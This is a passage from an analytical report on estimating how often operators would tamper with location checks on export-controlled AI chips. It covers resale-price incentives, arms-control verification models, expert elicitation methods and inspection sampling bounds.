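The expected penalty is the detection probability times what the operator would lose if the verifier caught it. If an honest operator would lose just as much from a false alarm, the multiplier should be the detection probability minus the false alarm rate, because the operator faces that risk even if it complies.

A verifier won't know the exact cost of the bypass, but it can express its uncertainty as a probability distribution. Suppose, for illustration, that tampering would gain an operator $20,000 per chip and the expected penalty is $10,000. The bypass cost has a median of $20,000 per chip and follows a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm is ln 3, which gives about a two-thirds chance that the cost is within a factor of three of the median, between roughly $6,700 and $60,000.

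Tampering pays if the bypass costs less than $10,000. That threshold is ln(10,000 / 20,000) / ln 3 = −0.63 standard deviations from the median, so the probability that tampering pays is about 26%. If the expected penalty rises to $15,000, the bypass has to cost less than $5,000, and the probability falls to about 10%.

The same calculation divides these operators into Weissenberger's types. If the verifier can choose any expected penalty between $10,000 and $15,000, about 10% of them are violators, who would profit from tampering even at the highest penalty. Another 16% are deterrable, meaning they would profit at the lowest penalty but not at the highest. The remaining 74% comply at any penalty in the range.

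The 26% has two possible meanings. If bypass costs differ from operator to operator, about a quarter of operators would tamper. If every operator faces the same unknown cost, tampering is worthwhile either for all of them, with 26% probability, or for none. The prior for any one chip is 26% either way, but under a shared cost, one confirmed case would show that tampering is worthwhile for every operator in the same position.

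These results apply only to operators with a motive to tamper, which most cloud companies would not have under a location check. If operators with a motive hold 3% of chips, the share in the earlier smuggling estimate, and those that tamper do so with all their chips, the tampering rate per chip is 0.8% at the lower penalty and 0.3% at the higher one. The gain from tampering also depends on the operator's next-best option. If a company could make $15,000 per chip by selling its chips legally and buying others, a $20,000 gain per chip from tampering would leave it only $5,000 better off.

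### Resale premiums in 2026

Published prices can replace the illustrative gain, at least for operators that want to sell chips in China. In 2024 and 2025 the premium was close to $20,000 per chip. Epoch AI's list includes both the manufacturer's price and the resale price for two deals, and the difference was about $10,000 per chip in one and $26,000 in the other.

Premiums have risen sharply since then. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips cost about $1 million in China in April 2026 (The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*). In June it cost about $1.1 million there, against roughly $400,000 in the United States (TechSpot, *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*). By 10 October, sellers in Shenzhen were asking over 17 million yuan, or about $2.4 million, according to an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing, which put the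 US price at about $550,000 (财经杂志 2026, *倒卖B300*). Offers reached as much as $3.4 million in late November (Ferreira 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). In early December, 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, cited a price of $3 million reported by the South China Morning Post.

The table uses a US price of $400,000 for June and $550,000 for the other months. The last column keeps the illustrative bypass cost and the $10,000 expected penalty.

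| Month in 2026 | Server price in China | Premium per chip | Probability that tampering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | $1.0 million | $56,000 | 78% |
| June | $1.1 million | $88,000 | 89% |
| October | $2.4 million | $235,000 | 99% |
| December | $3.0 million | $306,000 | 99% |

Asking prices probably overstate what a tamperer could earn. 财经杂志 followed a dealer who spent two months looking for B300 servers without completing a sale. One night he waited outside a Shenzhen hotel where a server owner was said to be staying, and found 40 or 50 other middlemen there. Fraud was common, and many of the servers on offer did not exist. According to 方, Shenzhen resellers said in December that B300 servers had sold out. A seller with real servers would also have to share the premium with brokers and shippers. But even if the operator kept a fifth of December's premium, it would gain about $61,000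 per chip, three times the illustrative figure.

Enforcement raises the premium. Industry sources told The Standard that prices rose sharply after a crackdown on smuggling cut supply. A calculation that holds the gain fixed therefore overstates how much a tougher policy deters. If the expected penalty rose from $10,000 to $15,000 and scarcity added $5,000 to the premium, the probability that tampering pays would stay at 26%.

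A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has had a similar effect. It restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips abroad, which the earlier smuggling estimate treated as a mostly legal alternative. B300 rental prices inside China have risen by nearly 10% since mid-November, according to 方. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers outside China are offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. The rule has left some owners with chips they can't use as planned and raised the price those chips would fetch in China. Most owners will presumably sell or rent them legally. Still, the smuggling estimate's low case, in which only 2% of blocked smugglers turned to tampering, now looks too low because it assumed that renting abroad would remain legal.

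An operator that hides a training run from a meter gains the value of the computing it was not allowed to do. Resale premiums don't measure that gain, but rental prices give a rough upper limit. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States in late November, down from $7.72 in October. At the November price, the illustrative $20,000 would pay for a little less than four months of continuous use.

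### Penalties and the cost of a bypass

US export law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, which for a B300 server is about $137,500 per chip. If the verifier detected 25% of violations, Epoch AI's median guess for smuggling, and always collected the maximum fine, the expected penalty would be about $34,000 per chip. With the same illustrative bypass cost, the probability that tampering was profitable would have been 53% at April's premium and 99% at December's. Even if detection were certain, the maximum fine would be smaller than December's full premium.

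Prison sentences and the loss of future business may deter more than fines. For example, a cloud company with 10,000 B300s could gain about $31 million by moving 100 of them to China at December's premium. At the US rental price, its fleet would earn up to $630 million a year. If the company had a 10% chance of losing its chip supply and a year's revenue, its expected loss would be $63 million, twice the gain. Revenue overstates the loss, though, because the company would also save some running costs.

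There is much less evidence on bypass costs. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors. They showed that stolen keys could also undermine the protected mode of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The attack did not target location checks, and the equipment price excludes skilled labour, so that price can't replace the $20,000 median. The attack does show that equipment need not be a large part of the cost.

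The labour cost per chip depends on how many chips the operator uses the method on. A method that takes $2 million to develop costs $2,000 per chip for an operator with 1,000 chips and $20 per chip for one with 100,000. The cost may be close to zero for an operator that can download someone else's bypass. A single distribution for all operators hides these differences, so a verifier would do better to estimate the cost separately for large operators, small ones, and those with access to someone else's method.

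### Why better monitoring can make an alarm less convincing

In the 1980s, Reagan administration officials wanted verification systems that would give unambiguous evidence of Soviet cheating. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) showed that a better system can leave the inspector less sure whether an alarm indicates cheating. Better monitoring deters cheating, and the resulting drop in the prior probability of cheating can outweigh the improvement in the evidence.

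In O'Neill's model, the inspected state knows how much it would gain from undetected cheating, but the inspector knows only the range of possible gains. The state cheats if its gain is large enough to justify the risk of an accusation. The inspector sees a test result that signals guilt or innocence, then decides whether to accuse. O'Neill solved for the pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, then repeated the calculation with a better test.

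| | Original test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Signals guilt if the state cheats | 30% | 76% |
| Signals guilt if the state complies | 20% | 10% |
| Prior probability of cheating | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of cheating after a guilty signal | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of cheating after an innocent signal | 50% | 3% |

A guilty signal from the better test is much stronger evidence than one from the old test, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 instead of 1.5, yet the inspector should believe it less. An inspector who used the new test but kept the old prior of 53% would think a guilty signal was about 90% likely to be right, when the correct figure is 50%.

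The same thing can happen with chips. Suppose an operator would lose $50,000 per chip if the verifier caught it, and a better check raises the detection probability from 20% to 30% while the false alarm rate stays at 0.5%. The expected penalty rises from $10,000 to $15,000 per chip, so the prior falls from 0.8% to 0.3%, as in the illustrative calculation above. The probability that an alarm is real then falls from about 24% to about 16%.

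The prior falls only if operators know about the improvement. If the verifier introduced the better check secretly, the prior would stay at 0.8% and an alarm would be 32% likely to be real. A verifier therefore needs a record of what operators knew about its methods, and when, to choose the right prior. Even accurate past tampering rates can also mislead it after an upgrade.

Better monitoring can increase cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, a new test was much less likely to accuse the innocent but only slightly better at catching the guilty. The inspector therefore became more cautious about making accusations. The false alarm rate fell from 24% to 10%, the detection probability fell from 46.7% to 46.2%, and cheating rose from 12.5% to 14.3%. More generally, if cheating becomes less worthwhile even when the inspector doesn't notice it, less of it occurs, and the inspector should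 demand stronger evidence before accusing anyone. Making chips harder to alter would have this effect.

Deterrence can lower the prior further in Weissenberger's model than in O'Neill's. Weissenberger's inspector commits in advance to accusing whenever a reading crosses the threshold, so every deterrable state complies. Any alarm from such a state is then false, which tempts the inspector to ignore it, and a state that expected this would start to cheat. O'Neill doubted that governments can make such commitments unless something binds them, and in his model some cheating always remains. A chip law could bind the verifier by requiring an on-site audit after every alarm. If the verifier is free to ignore alarms, it should assume that deterrence is weaker and use a higher prior.

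### Testing the condition against real behaviour

Governments pursue more than money, as Iraq's conduct under sanctions showed. A government that wanted computing power for its armed forces might pay far more than the market price. Weissenberger's payoffs can include such motives, but an analyst must then guess what the government values because there are no prices to look up.

Companies don't follow the condition exactly either. It would have predicted tampering by nearly all British lorry owners, but examiners found it on only 7.8% of the lorries they searched. Even if the examiners missed half the cases, the prediction would have been more than six times too high. The 99% estimate for chip operators at December's prices could be just as exaggerated.

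Incentives did better at predicting which groups would tamper more. Cryptocurrency miners tampered more than gamers, and pickup owners tampered more in North Dakota than in California, which tests emissions regularly. These comparisons support using incentives to rank operators rather than to calculate absolute rates.

The illustrative model shows why a ranking can still hold when its inputs are poor. The table compares two operators with the same $10,000 expected penalty and the same distribution of bypass costs but different gains.

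| Median bypass cost per chip | Gain of $20,000 | Gain of $56,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 74% | 98% |
| $20,000 | 26% | 78% |
| $80,000 | 3% | 31% |

The operator with more to gain is always more likely to tamper, but its probability of tampering ranges from 31% to 98%. The ranking is less reliable if the operators differ in several ways. A shell company with a $20,000 gain and no fear of punishment would have a 50% probability of tampering, while an established company with a $56,000 gain and an expected penalty of $60,000 would not tamper at all. The verifier needs reasonable estimates of both the penalties and the gains to rank these two correctly.

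In *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Verification Regimes*, Strait and Edmunds (1991) mapped the steps a state would take to build and deploy forbidden weapons in secret. Experts estimated the chance of completing each step undetected, and Strait and Edmunds multiplied these chances to find the route least likely to be detected. They called the estimates subjective judgments and used the results to rank verification measures by how much they would deter cheating.

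In their example, a cheater could make components by a method with an 80% chance of escaping notice or another with a 90% chance. The best complete route used the 90% method and had a 56.7% chance of success. Closer monitoring of the 80% method would achieve nothing, because the cheater was not going to use it. If inspectors blocked the 90% method, the cheater would switch, and its chance of success would fall only to 50.4%. A verifier that made one chip bypass more expensive would likewise achieve little if operators had another that was nearly as good.

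Strait and Edmunds also recommended changing any disputed input to see whether the conclusion changed, but this would not reveal an error that everyone shared. Weissenberger noted in January 1991 that growing trust in the Soviet Union favoured less strict verification, and his model supports this if the inspector is confident that its partner is a complier. At the time, the Soviet government had not acknowledged its germ-weapons programme. O'Neill said his model was meant to clarify reasoning, not to make numerical predictions.

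Estimates based on incentives also go out of date as attack tools improve and researchers publish new methods. If the median bypass cost in the illustrative model halved every year while the gain and the penalty stayed the same, the probability that tampering pays would rise from 26% to 50% after one year and 74% after two. The gain can change even faster, as B300 prices did in 2026. A verifier would need to update the calculation at least every few months, and immediately after a new bypass or a major change in export rules.

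The overall rate can also come from another source, with incentives used only to divide it among operators. Suppose the average rate is 0.3% per chip, the middle case in the smuggling estimate, and half the chips belong to operators with a $20,000 gain and half to operators with a $56,000 gain. Across the three bypass costs in the table, the rate is between 0.34% and 0.55% for the high-gain group and between 0.05% and 0.26% for the low-gain group. The bypass cost then matters much less for the high-gain group, although both results are only as reliable as the 0.3% figure.

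## Asking experts: the US bioterrorism risk assessment

An incentive model needs inputs that nobody has measured, such as the cost of a bypass, and analysts often get them by asking experts. They can also ask experts for the probability of tampering itself. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did something similar in 2006, when it asked experts how likely terrorists were to carry out various biological attacks. The experts had hardly any precedents. The most recent deadly attack in the United States, the anthrax letters of 2001, had killed five people.

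### How the assessment produced its probabilities

DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, to assess 28 biological agents. For each agent, Battelle's analysts built an event tree, a diagram that splits an attack into stages, with a branch for each possible outcome of a stage. Each tree had 17 stages, including choosing a target, producing the agent, transporting it and getting past the authorities. Multiplying the probabilities along a path through the tree gives the probability of that scenario.

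Groups of experts agreed on a probability for each branch and apparently gave a range around it, according to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, part of a 2008 review. Software then drew 500 sets of probabilities from those ranges and calculated expected deaths. A typical scenario had a probability of around 1 in 10 billion, assuming terrorists used a given agent, and could kill tens of thousands of people.

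Nobody can sensibly judge whether an event has a probability of 1 in 10 billion or 1 in a billion. The tree replaces that question with easier ones, but errors multiply along each path. If experts overestimated the probability at each of the 17 steps by 50%, the result would be about 1,000 times too high. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about fivefold. This is a good reason to ask experts about only a few factors when estimating chip tampering. With the three factors in the earlier decomposition of the tampering rate, overestimating each by 50% would make the result 3.4 times too high.

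Accounts differ on who the experts were. The National Academies reported that most came from Battelle itself, while DHS said it had asked intelligence analysts. DHS scaled the results so that the risks of all 28 agents added up to 1, and did not publish the scaling factor, so readers could see which agents ranked highest but not how likely an attack was. A chip verifier can't use such a ranking as a prior, because Bayes' rule requires an absolute probability.

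### The objection to treating choices as chance

The National Research Council, which carried out the 2008 review at DHS's request, objected most strongly to how the tree handled terrorists' decisions. Unlike earthquakes, terrorists study defences and adapt to them. The Council's committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In the DHS tree, the probability that terrorists would choose an agent stayed the same even if scientists discovered that it was far deadlier than they had thought.

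The committee proposed three alternatives. The first was a decision tree in which terrorists pick the branch that best serves their aims, while chance still determines things such as whether an agent works. The second was a model in which the defender invests first, the attacker responds to the visible defences, and the defender then limits the damage. The third was a game-theory model with random variation in the consequences. All three calculate the attacker's choice, as the arms-control models in the previous section do.

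Parnell, who had chaired the committee, made the case with Borio and colleagues in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), using the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the use of planes, so the calculated risk would have looked insignificant. This argument is less convincing than the main objection, because any one detailed scenario should have a small probability and the assessment added up all the scenarios for each agent.

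The committee also found mathematical mistakes. If terrorists have a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, a successful first attack leads to 10 attacks on average, counting the first. The assessment's formula gave 1.25, and a replacement that Battelle offered gave 91. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

### DHS's defence

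DHS (2008) replied to a draft of the review that only one of the alleged errors was real and that it had not affected the results. On the main objection, it said that the intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, so the numbers already reflected an intelligent adversary. It also criticised the alternatives for assuming that terrorists know which choices will do the most damage, which even the US government's own models could not always predict. Terrorists act on the consequences they expect, and nobody had data on those expectations.

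DHS supported its reply with a poll of prominent risk analysts, including Vicki Bier and Ralph Keeney, who were not necessarily familiar with the assessment. In 2010 Barry Ezell, Steve Bennett, Detlof von Winterfeldt and two co-authors published a fuller defence. They argued that no single method was likely to be enough to assess terrorism risk and that event trees could be used alongside decision trees and game theory. Bennett had managed the assessment, and Ezell and von Winterfeldt had run the poll.

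DHS was right that a model of a perfect optimiser can mislead. The incentive condition, for example, greatly overestimated tampering by British lorry owners. The committee wrote that its approach does not require anyone to predict what terrorists will do, and that it produces a conservative estimate of risk. A conservative estimate suits a government deciding where to build defences, but a verifier that used a deliberately high prior to interpret alarms would accuse too many innocent operators.

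The committee was right that a fixed probability goes out of date when defences change. A chip verifier can account for this by asking experts conditional questions, such as how many operators would tamper if it inspected every site once a year, and how many would if it made no inspections.

### When the attacker knows more than the experts

Brown, who had also served on the committee, and Cox argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that even well-calibrated experts can give bad advice. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one attack, or to 200,000 for both.

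The terrorists may be able to find out in advance whether B will work. If so, there is a 60% chance that they go ahead with B and a 40% chance that they try A instead. An analyst who expects them to choose B would put the whole defence there, which saves 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the defence saves 576,000. The analyst chooses the worse defence even though the experts' estimates of 30% and 60% are both correct, because the terrorists know more by the time they act.

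Likewise, a chip operator can try several bypasses on a few chips in private and use only one that seems to escape notice. If engineers measure a detection probability of 92% across all the bypasses they can think of, the probability for the ones operators use will probably be lower.

Publishing an estimate can also make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine terrorists who read a published ranking of five attacks and choose the middle one because they assume that the defender has prepared for the top two and that the bottom two won't work. Similarly, if a verifier announced that it assigned large cloud companies a very low prior and would rarely inspect them, it would give those companies a reason to tamper. The verifier can reduce this problem by publishing its method and keeping the estimates for each class of operator confidential.

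Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence that does least badly across the range of probabilities consistent with what the attacker might know. But someone has to set that range, and experts disagree about ranges too. Published estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear terrorism run from one in three billion to more than one in two.

### Senator Lugar's survey

A simpler way to consult experts is to send them a questionnaire. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported what 85 security experts thought about the risk of attack with weapons of mass destruction. Richard Lugar, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent out 132 questionnaires. He warned that the survey was not a scientific poll.

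| Type of attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The nuclear question covered any nuclear attack anywhere in the world, and the other questions covered major terrorist attacks. The ten-year chemical median is probably a mistake. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) counted the answers in Lugar's charts and found that only 35 of the 80 experts had answered below 20%, so the median should be at least 20%.

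The experts disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. On a nuclear attack within ten years, one expert answered zero and four answered 100%. Thirteen answers fell between 50% and 59%, while the ranges just below and just above had one each. Many of the 13 probably answered exactly 50%, which people often use to mean that they don't know.

Booker and colleagues report that none of these attacks had occurred by 2024 and conclude that the experts predicted poorly. That conclusion is too strong for most of the experts, because only the four who were certain of an attack were clearly wrong. The average nuclear estimate of 29.2% implied a 71% chance of no attack in ten years, and an estimate of 1% implied a 99% chance, so the likelihood ratio between them is only 1.4. Even twenty years without an attack had a 49% chance under the average five-year estimate. When Booker and colleagues used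 the survey answers as a prior and updated it on the absence of attacks, the ten-year nuclear average fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

The four types of attack are slightly more informative when taken together. Lugar put their combined risk over ten years at up to 70%, which left as little as a 30% chance of no attack. A sceptic who had put the risk at 5% would have given that outcome a 95% chance, about three times as much. This is mild evidence that the group was too pessimistic.

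The survey's wording also makes it hard to score. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq set off a series of bombs containing chlorine, but the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths. It's unclear whether these bombings count as a "major" chemical attack, because Lugar's question didn't define the term or specify whether the chemical itself had to cause the deaths. A survey question about tampering would need clearer definitions.

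### Three ways to run a panel

Researchers have developed several protocols to get better answers from experts than a questionnaire would. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, designed the best-known way of weighting experts by their performance. The analyst first writes ten or more test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, but the experts don't know. For each quantity, every expert privately gives a median and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The analyst scores these answers, then asks about the quantity of interest and averages the experts' probability distributions, using weights based on the scores.

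An expert's weight is a calibration score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would do at least as badly by chance. With ten test questions, about one true answer should fall outside the ranges. An expert whose ranges capture all ten, with five on each side of the medians, scores 0.55. An expert with three true answers below the ranges, three above, and the other four split evenly around the medians scores 0.0018. The second expert gets about 1/300 of the first expert's weight unless narrower ranges make up some of the difference, and many analysts would drop them.

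The Sheffield framework, which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, relies on discussion instead. The experts study a shared file of evidence and write down their own estimates. A facilitator shows the group these estimates and leads a discussion of why they differ. The group then agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. The facilitator works out what this distribution implies and asks whether the experts accept those implications.

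In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts research the question and each give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. They then see one another's answers, discuss the differences and revise their own answers in private. The analyst combines the revised answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus, as *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* explains.

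### How well the protocols work

Cooke's method has the longest record. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested it on 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check the results. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined measure of accuracy and narrowness. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights did better on calibration alone.

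IDEA has done well on questions with clear answers. In the replicability study, five groups of five people judged whether 25 social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work, and were right 84% of the time. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found that pooled estimates about the Great Barrier Reef were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and that discussion improved them further. The Sheffield framework is harder to score because its panels don't normally answer test questions.

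None of this shows that experts can tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. Social science findings fail to replicate about as often as they succeed, so a panel can learn from its mistakes fairly quickly. A better comparison is a 2025 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts about epidemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident. Their median estimate for one killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most of the experts expected this to happen after 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already done it by the time the study came out. Because the question was conditional, readers could switch to the 1.5% estimate despite the experts' large error about timing.

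*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for test questions whose answers are related. For example, ten counts from one agency's annual report are a weaker test than ten from unrelated sources. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to a panel of language models answering exam questions. With five test questions per subject, the panel got 85.85% right, compared with 86.52% for a simpler method that gave each model one weight for all subjects. With 50 per subject, Cooke's weights did better, by 87.42% to 86.78%. A chip panel with few test questions might therefore do better with equal weights.

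ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests forecasting, which exam questions do not. In its first results, experienced human forecasters beat the best language models, but models have improved so much since then that this ranking may no longer hold. They could be useful on the panel, especially for finding obscure cases and checking arithmetic. But models trained on much the same text will tend to make the same mistakes, so twenty models would not provide twenty independent opinions.

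### A panel on chip tampering

A panel of 15 to 20 people could include hardware security researchers, export investigators, data-centre engineers, former arms inspectors, specialists in the Chinese chip market and a few experienced forecasters. Booker defines experts as people whose peers recognise them as qualified in the subject. Few people would meet that standard in all these fields, so the specialists should present their evidence to the whole panel before anyone answers.

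The main question might read as follows:

*Consider all companies outside the United States that hold at least 1,000 governed chips with location checks on 31 December 2028. Out of every 1,000 such companies, how many will on that day have at least one chip whose location check they have deliberately disabled, altered or deceived? Include tampering that nobody has discovered, and leave out faults.*

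The date falls about a year after the draft law's requirement would begin. The answer is a share of companies on a given day. Since the true share may never be known, the panel should also forecast something checkable, such as how many of these companies US officials will publicly accuse of tampering by the end of 2029.

The experts should then estimate the three factors behind the tampering rate separately, with and without a working bypass in circulation. One expert might think that 10% of the companies want to evade, that 2% of those would tamper without a bypass and 50% with one, and that a bypass has a 20% chance of circulating. The share that tampers is then 10% × (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50%) = 1.16%, or about 12 in 1,000. If the same expert answered 1 in 1,000 to the main question, the facilitator should ask which of the two answers to change. If tamperers alter 5% of their chips on average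 and are no larger than other companies, the rate per chip is about 6 in 10,000.

The analyst should multiply each expert's own factors before averaging across experts. If one expert puts the first two factors at 2% each and another puts them at 50% each, their products are 0.04% and 25%, which average 12.5%. Averaging the factors first gives 26% for each factor and a product of 6.8%. The second method does not account for the expert who expects more evaders also expecting more of them to tamper.

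Earlier sections already supply some possible test questions.

| Test question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many end-use checks did the Commerce Department complete in fiscal year 2025? | 1,840 |
| What share of the State Department's arms-export checks closed that year had an unfavourable result? | 27% |
| Of every 1,000 lorries that British examiners searched in late 2017, how many had an emissions cheat device? | 78 |
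| Of every 10,000 trucks and buses that European police checked in one week of February 2021, how many had a manipulated tachograph? | 24 |

The last two questions are the better tests because they concern how often inspectors find deliberate evasion rather than how busy an agency is. Experts could look up all four answers or remember them from their work, so the panel should also forecast figures that agencies haven't yet published, such as the results of next year's checks.

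### Combining answers that differ ten-thousandfold

Analysts can combine the experts' answers in several ways, and the choice matters when events are rare. Suppose five experts put the tampering rate per chip at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 2.2%, while the geometric mean, the fifth root of the product, is 0.1%. With the check from the first worked example, an alarm would be 81% likely to be real if the prior were the arithmetic mean and 16% likely if it were the geometric mean.

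One expert supplies 90% of the arithmetic mean, whereas the geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers.

| Five answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 2.2% | 0.10% |
| Highest changes from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 | 1.2% | 0.09% |
| Lowest changes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million | 2.2% | 0.025% |
| Lowest changes to zero | 2.2% | 0% |

The difference remains when the analyst weights experts by their performance on test questions. If the expert who answered 1 in 1,000 earned half the weight and the others shared the rest equally, the arithmetic mean would still be 1.4%.

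The right choice depends on why the experts disagree. If each assumes different facts about the world and one of them is right, the verifier should use the arithmetic mean, weighted by how likely each expert is to be right. This might apply if one expert says 1 in 10 because they believe a bypass is already circulating. If all five are making noisy guesses about the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is a better estimate. In forecasting tournaments, methods close to the geometric mean have often beaten simple averages, but mostly on questions about much more likely events.

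The experts' reasons can help the analyst decide between the two, so Booker and colleagues recommend recording them. If discussion shows that the highest answer rests on a bypass the other experts didn't know about, the verifier should investigate that claim before averaging the answers. Either way, it should publish the individual answers anonymously so that readers can see whether 2.2% reflects a shared view or one worried expert's answer.

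### Conflicts of interest and shared sources

Many of the people who know most about chip tampering have a stake in the answer. Nvidia and its customers would benefit from a low estimate, while companies that sell security hardware and agencies seeking larger budgets would benefit from a high one. Excluding all of them would exclude much of the knowledge. *Co-designing and building an expert-elicited non-parametric Bayesian network model* recommends making each person's role clear and limiting the influence of their motives. People with a large stake could give evidence and answer questions without submitting estimates. The analyst could also recalculate the result with each interest group left out in turn, and should report any large change, such as the estimate tripling without Nvidia's employees.

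Experts without a stake may still share the same errors. The three smuggling estimates described earlier relied on largely the same newspaper investigations, and most of a chip panel would have read at least one of them. If the errors of 20 experts have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of about two independent experts:

effective number = 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

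At a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of experts is about four. Adding more people who have read the same sources would hardly help. The organisers would do better to recruit people with different evidence, such as a customs officer in Malaysia or an engineer who repairs servers in Shenzhen, and to collect first estimates before handing out a common file. Each expert should also list the sources that most influenced their estimate.

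### Governments that reject the panel

Under an international agreement, some governments would refuse to let a panel estimate how likely they are to cheat. Russia objected to the nuclear inspectorate's use of "state-specific factors", and China would probably not accept an estimate from a mostly American panel. The agreement could let each side nominate half the experts and could limit the questions to types of operator, such as cloud companies with more than 10,000 chips. Government nominees might still answer as their governments wished. Test questions would help identify some experts who estimate poorly, but not a skilled expert who answers the test questions honestly and lies only about the real one.

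The two governments could instead keep separate panels and agree in advance on what evidence would lead to an inspection. If one panel put the tampering rate at 0.01% per chip and the other at 1%, a single alarm with a likelihood ratio of 184 would raise their estimates to about 2% and 65%. A second alarm of the same strength from an independent check would raise both above 75%. The governments could agree to inspect after two such alarms without agreeing on a prior, as long as no single fault could set off both.

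## Learning the rate from inspections: clean results and doping tests

If one panel estimates the tampering rate at 0.01% and another at 1%, inspections can help determine which is closer. When tampering is rare, the first inspections will probably find none. Such a clean result is still informative if inspectors chose the chips at random and knew what to look for, whereas a lack of public reports may only mean that nobody looked.

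### The rule of three

Suppose inspectors pick n governed chips at random, take them apart and find no tampering. If the true rate is p and inspectors never miss a case, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^n

The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

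upper bound ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand clean chips put the bound at 0.3%. Inspectors need about 30,000 clean chips to bring it down to 1 in 10,000, the rate in the first worked example. If taking a chip apart ruins it, replacing 30,000 of them would cost about $2 billion, at October's US price of about $550,000 for a server with eight B300 chips.

The rule means that any rate above 3/n would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. Concluding that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n would require a prior.

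Real inspectors miss cases. If they recognise tampering with detection probability d, a randomly chosen chip reveals tampering with probability p × d, and the bound becomes

upper bound ≈ 3 / (n × d)

Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 32,600 clean chips at a detection probability of 92%, and 120,000 at 25%. Since the bound depends only on the number of clean chips times the detection probability (n × d), a weak but cheap check can be better value than a thorough one. A remote check that detects 10% of cases at a hundredth of the cost of dismantling gives the same bound for a tenth of the money, provided that inspectors can rule out its false alarms. Repeating the check on the same chips may add nothing, because a bypass that evades it once will probably evade it again.

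### A thousand chips from ten operators

The rule of three treats every chip as a separate piece of evidence, but one operator's decision can affect thousands of chips. Suppose the 1,000 clean chips came from ten operators, 100 from each. Even if each operator's 100 chips were certain to reveal any cheating, inspectors would have observed only ten decisions. The upper bound on the share of operators that cheat would be

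1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

If cheaters alter all their chips and operators are about the same size, 26% is also the bound on the share of chips that are altered. That is almost 90 times the 0.3% from the rule of three.

Inspecting 100 of an operator's chips may also fail to reveal tampering. In the earlier example, each tampering operator altered 1% of its chips. A random sample of 100 would include at least one altered chip with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so the bound on the share of operators that cheat rises to 41%. Spreading the same 1,000 inspected chips over more operators gives a tighter bound. The figures below assume that there are many more operators than inspectors visit.

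| Where the 1,000 chips come from | Bound if cheaters alter every chip | Bound if cheaters alter 1% of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from each of 10 operators | 26% | 41% |
| 10 from each of 100 operators | 3% | 31% |

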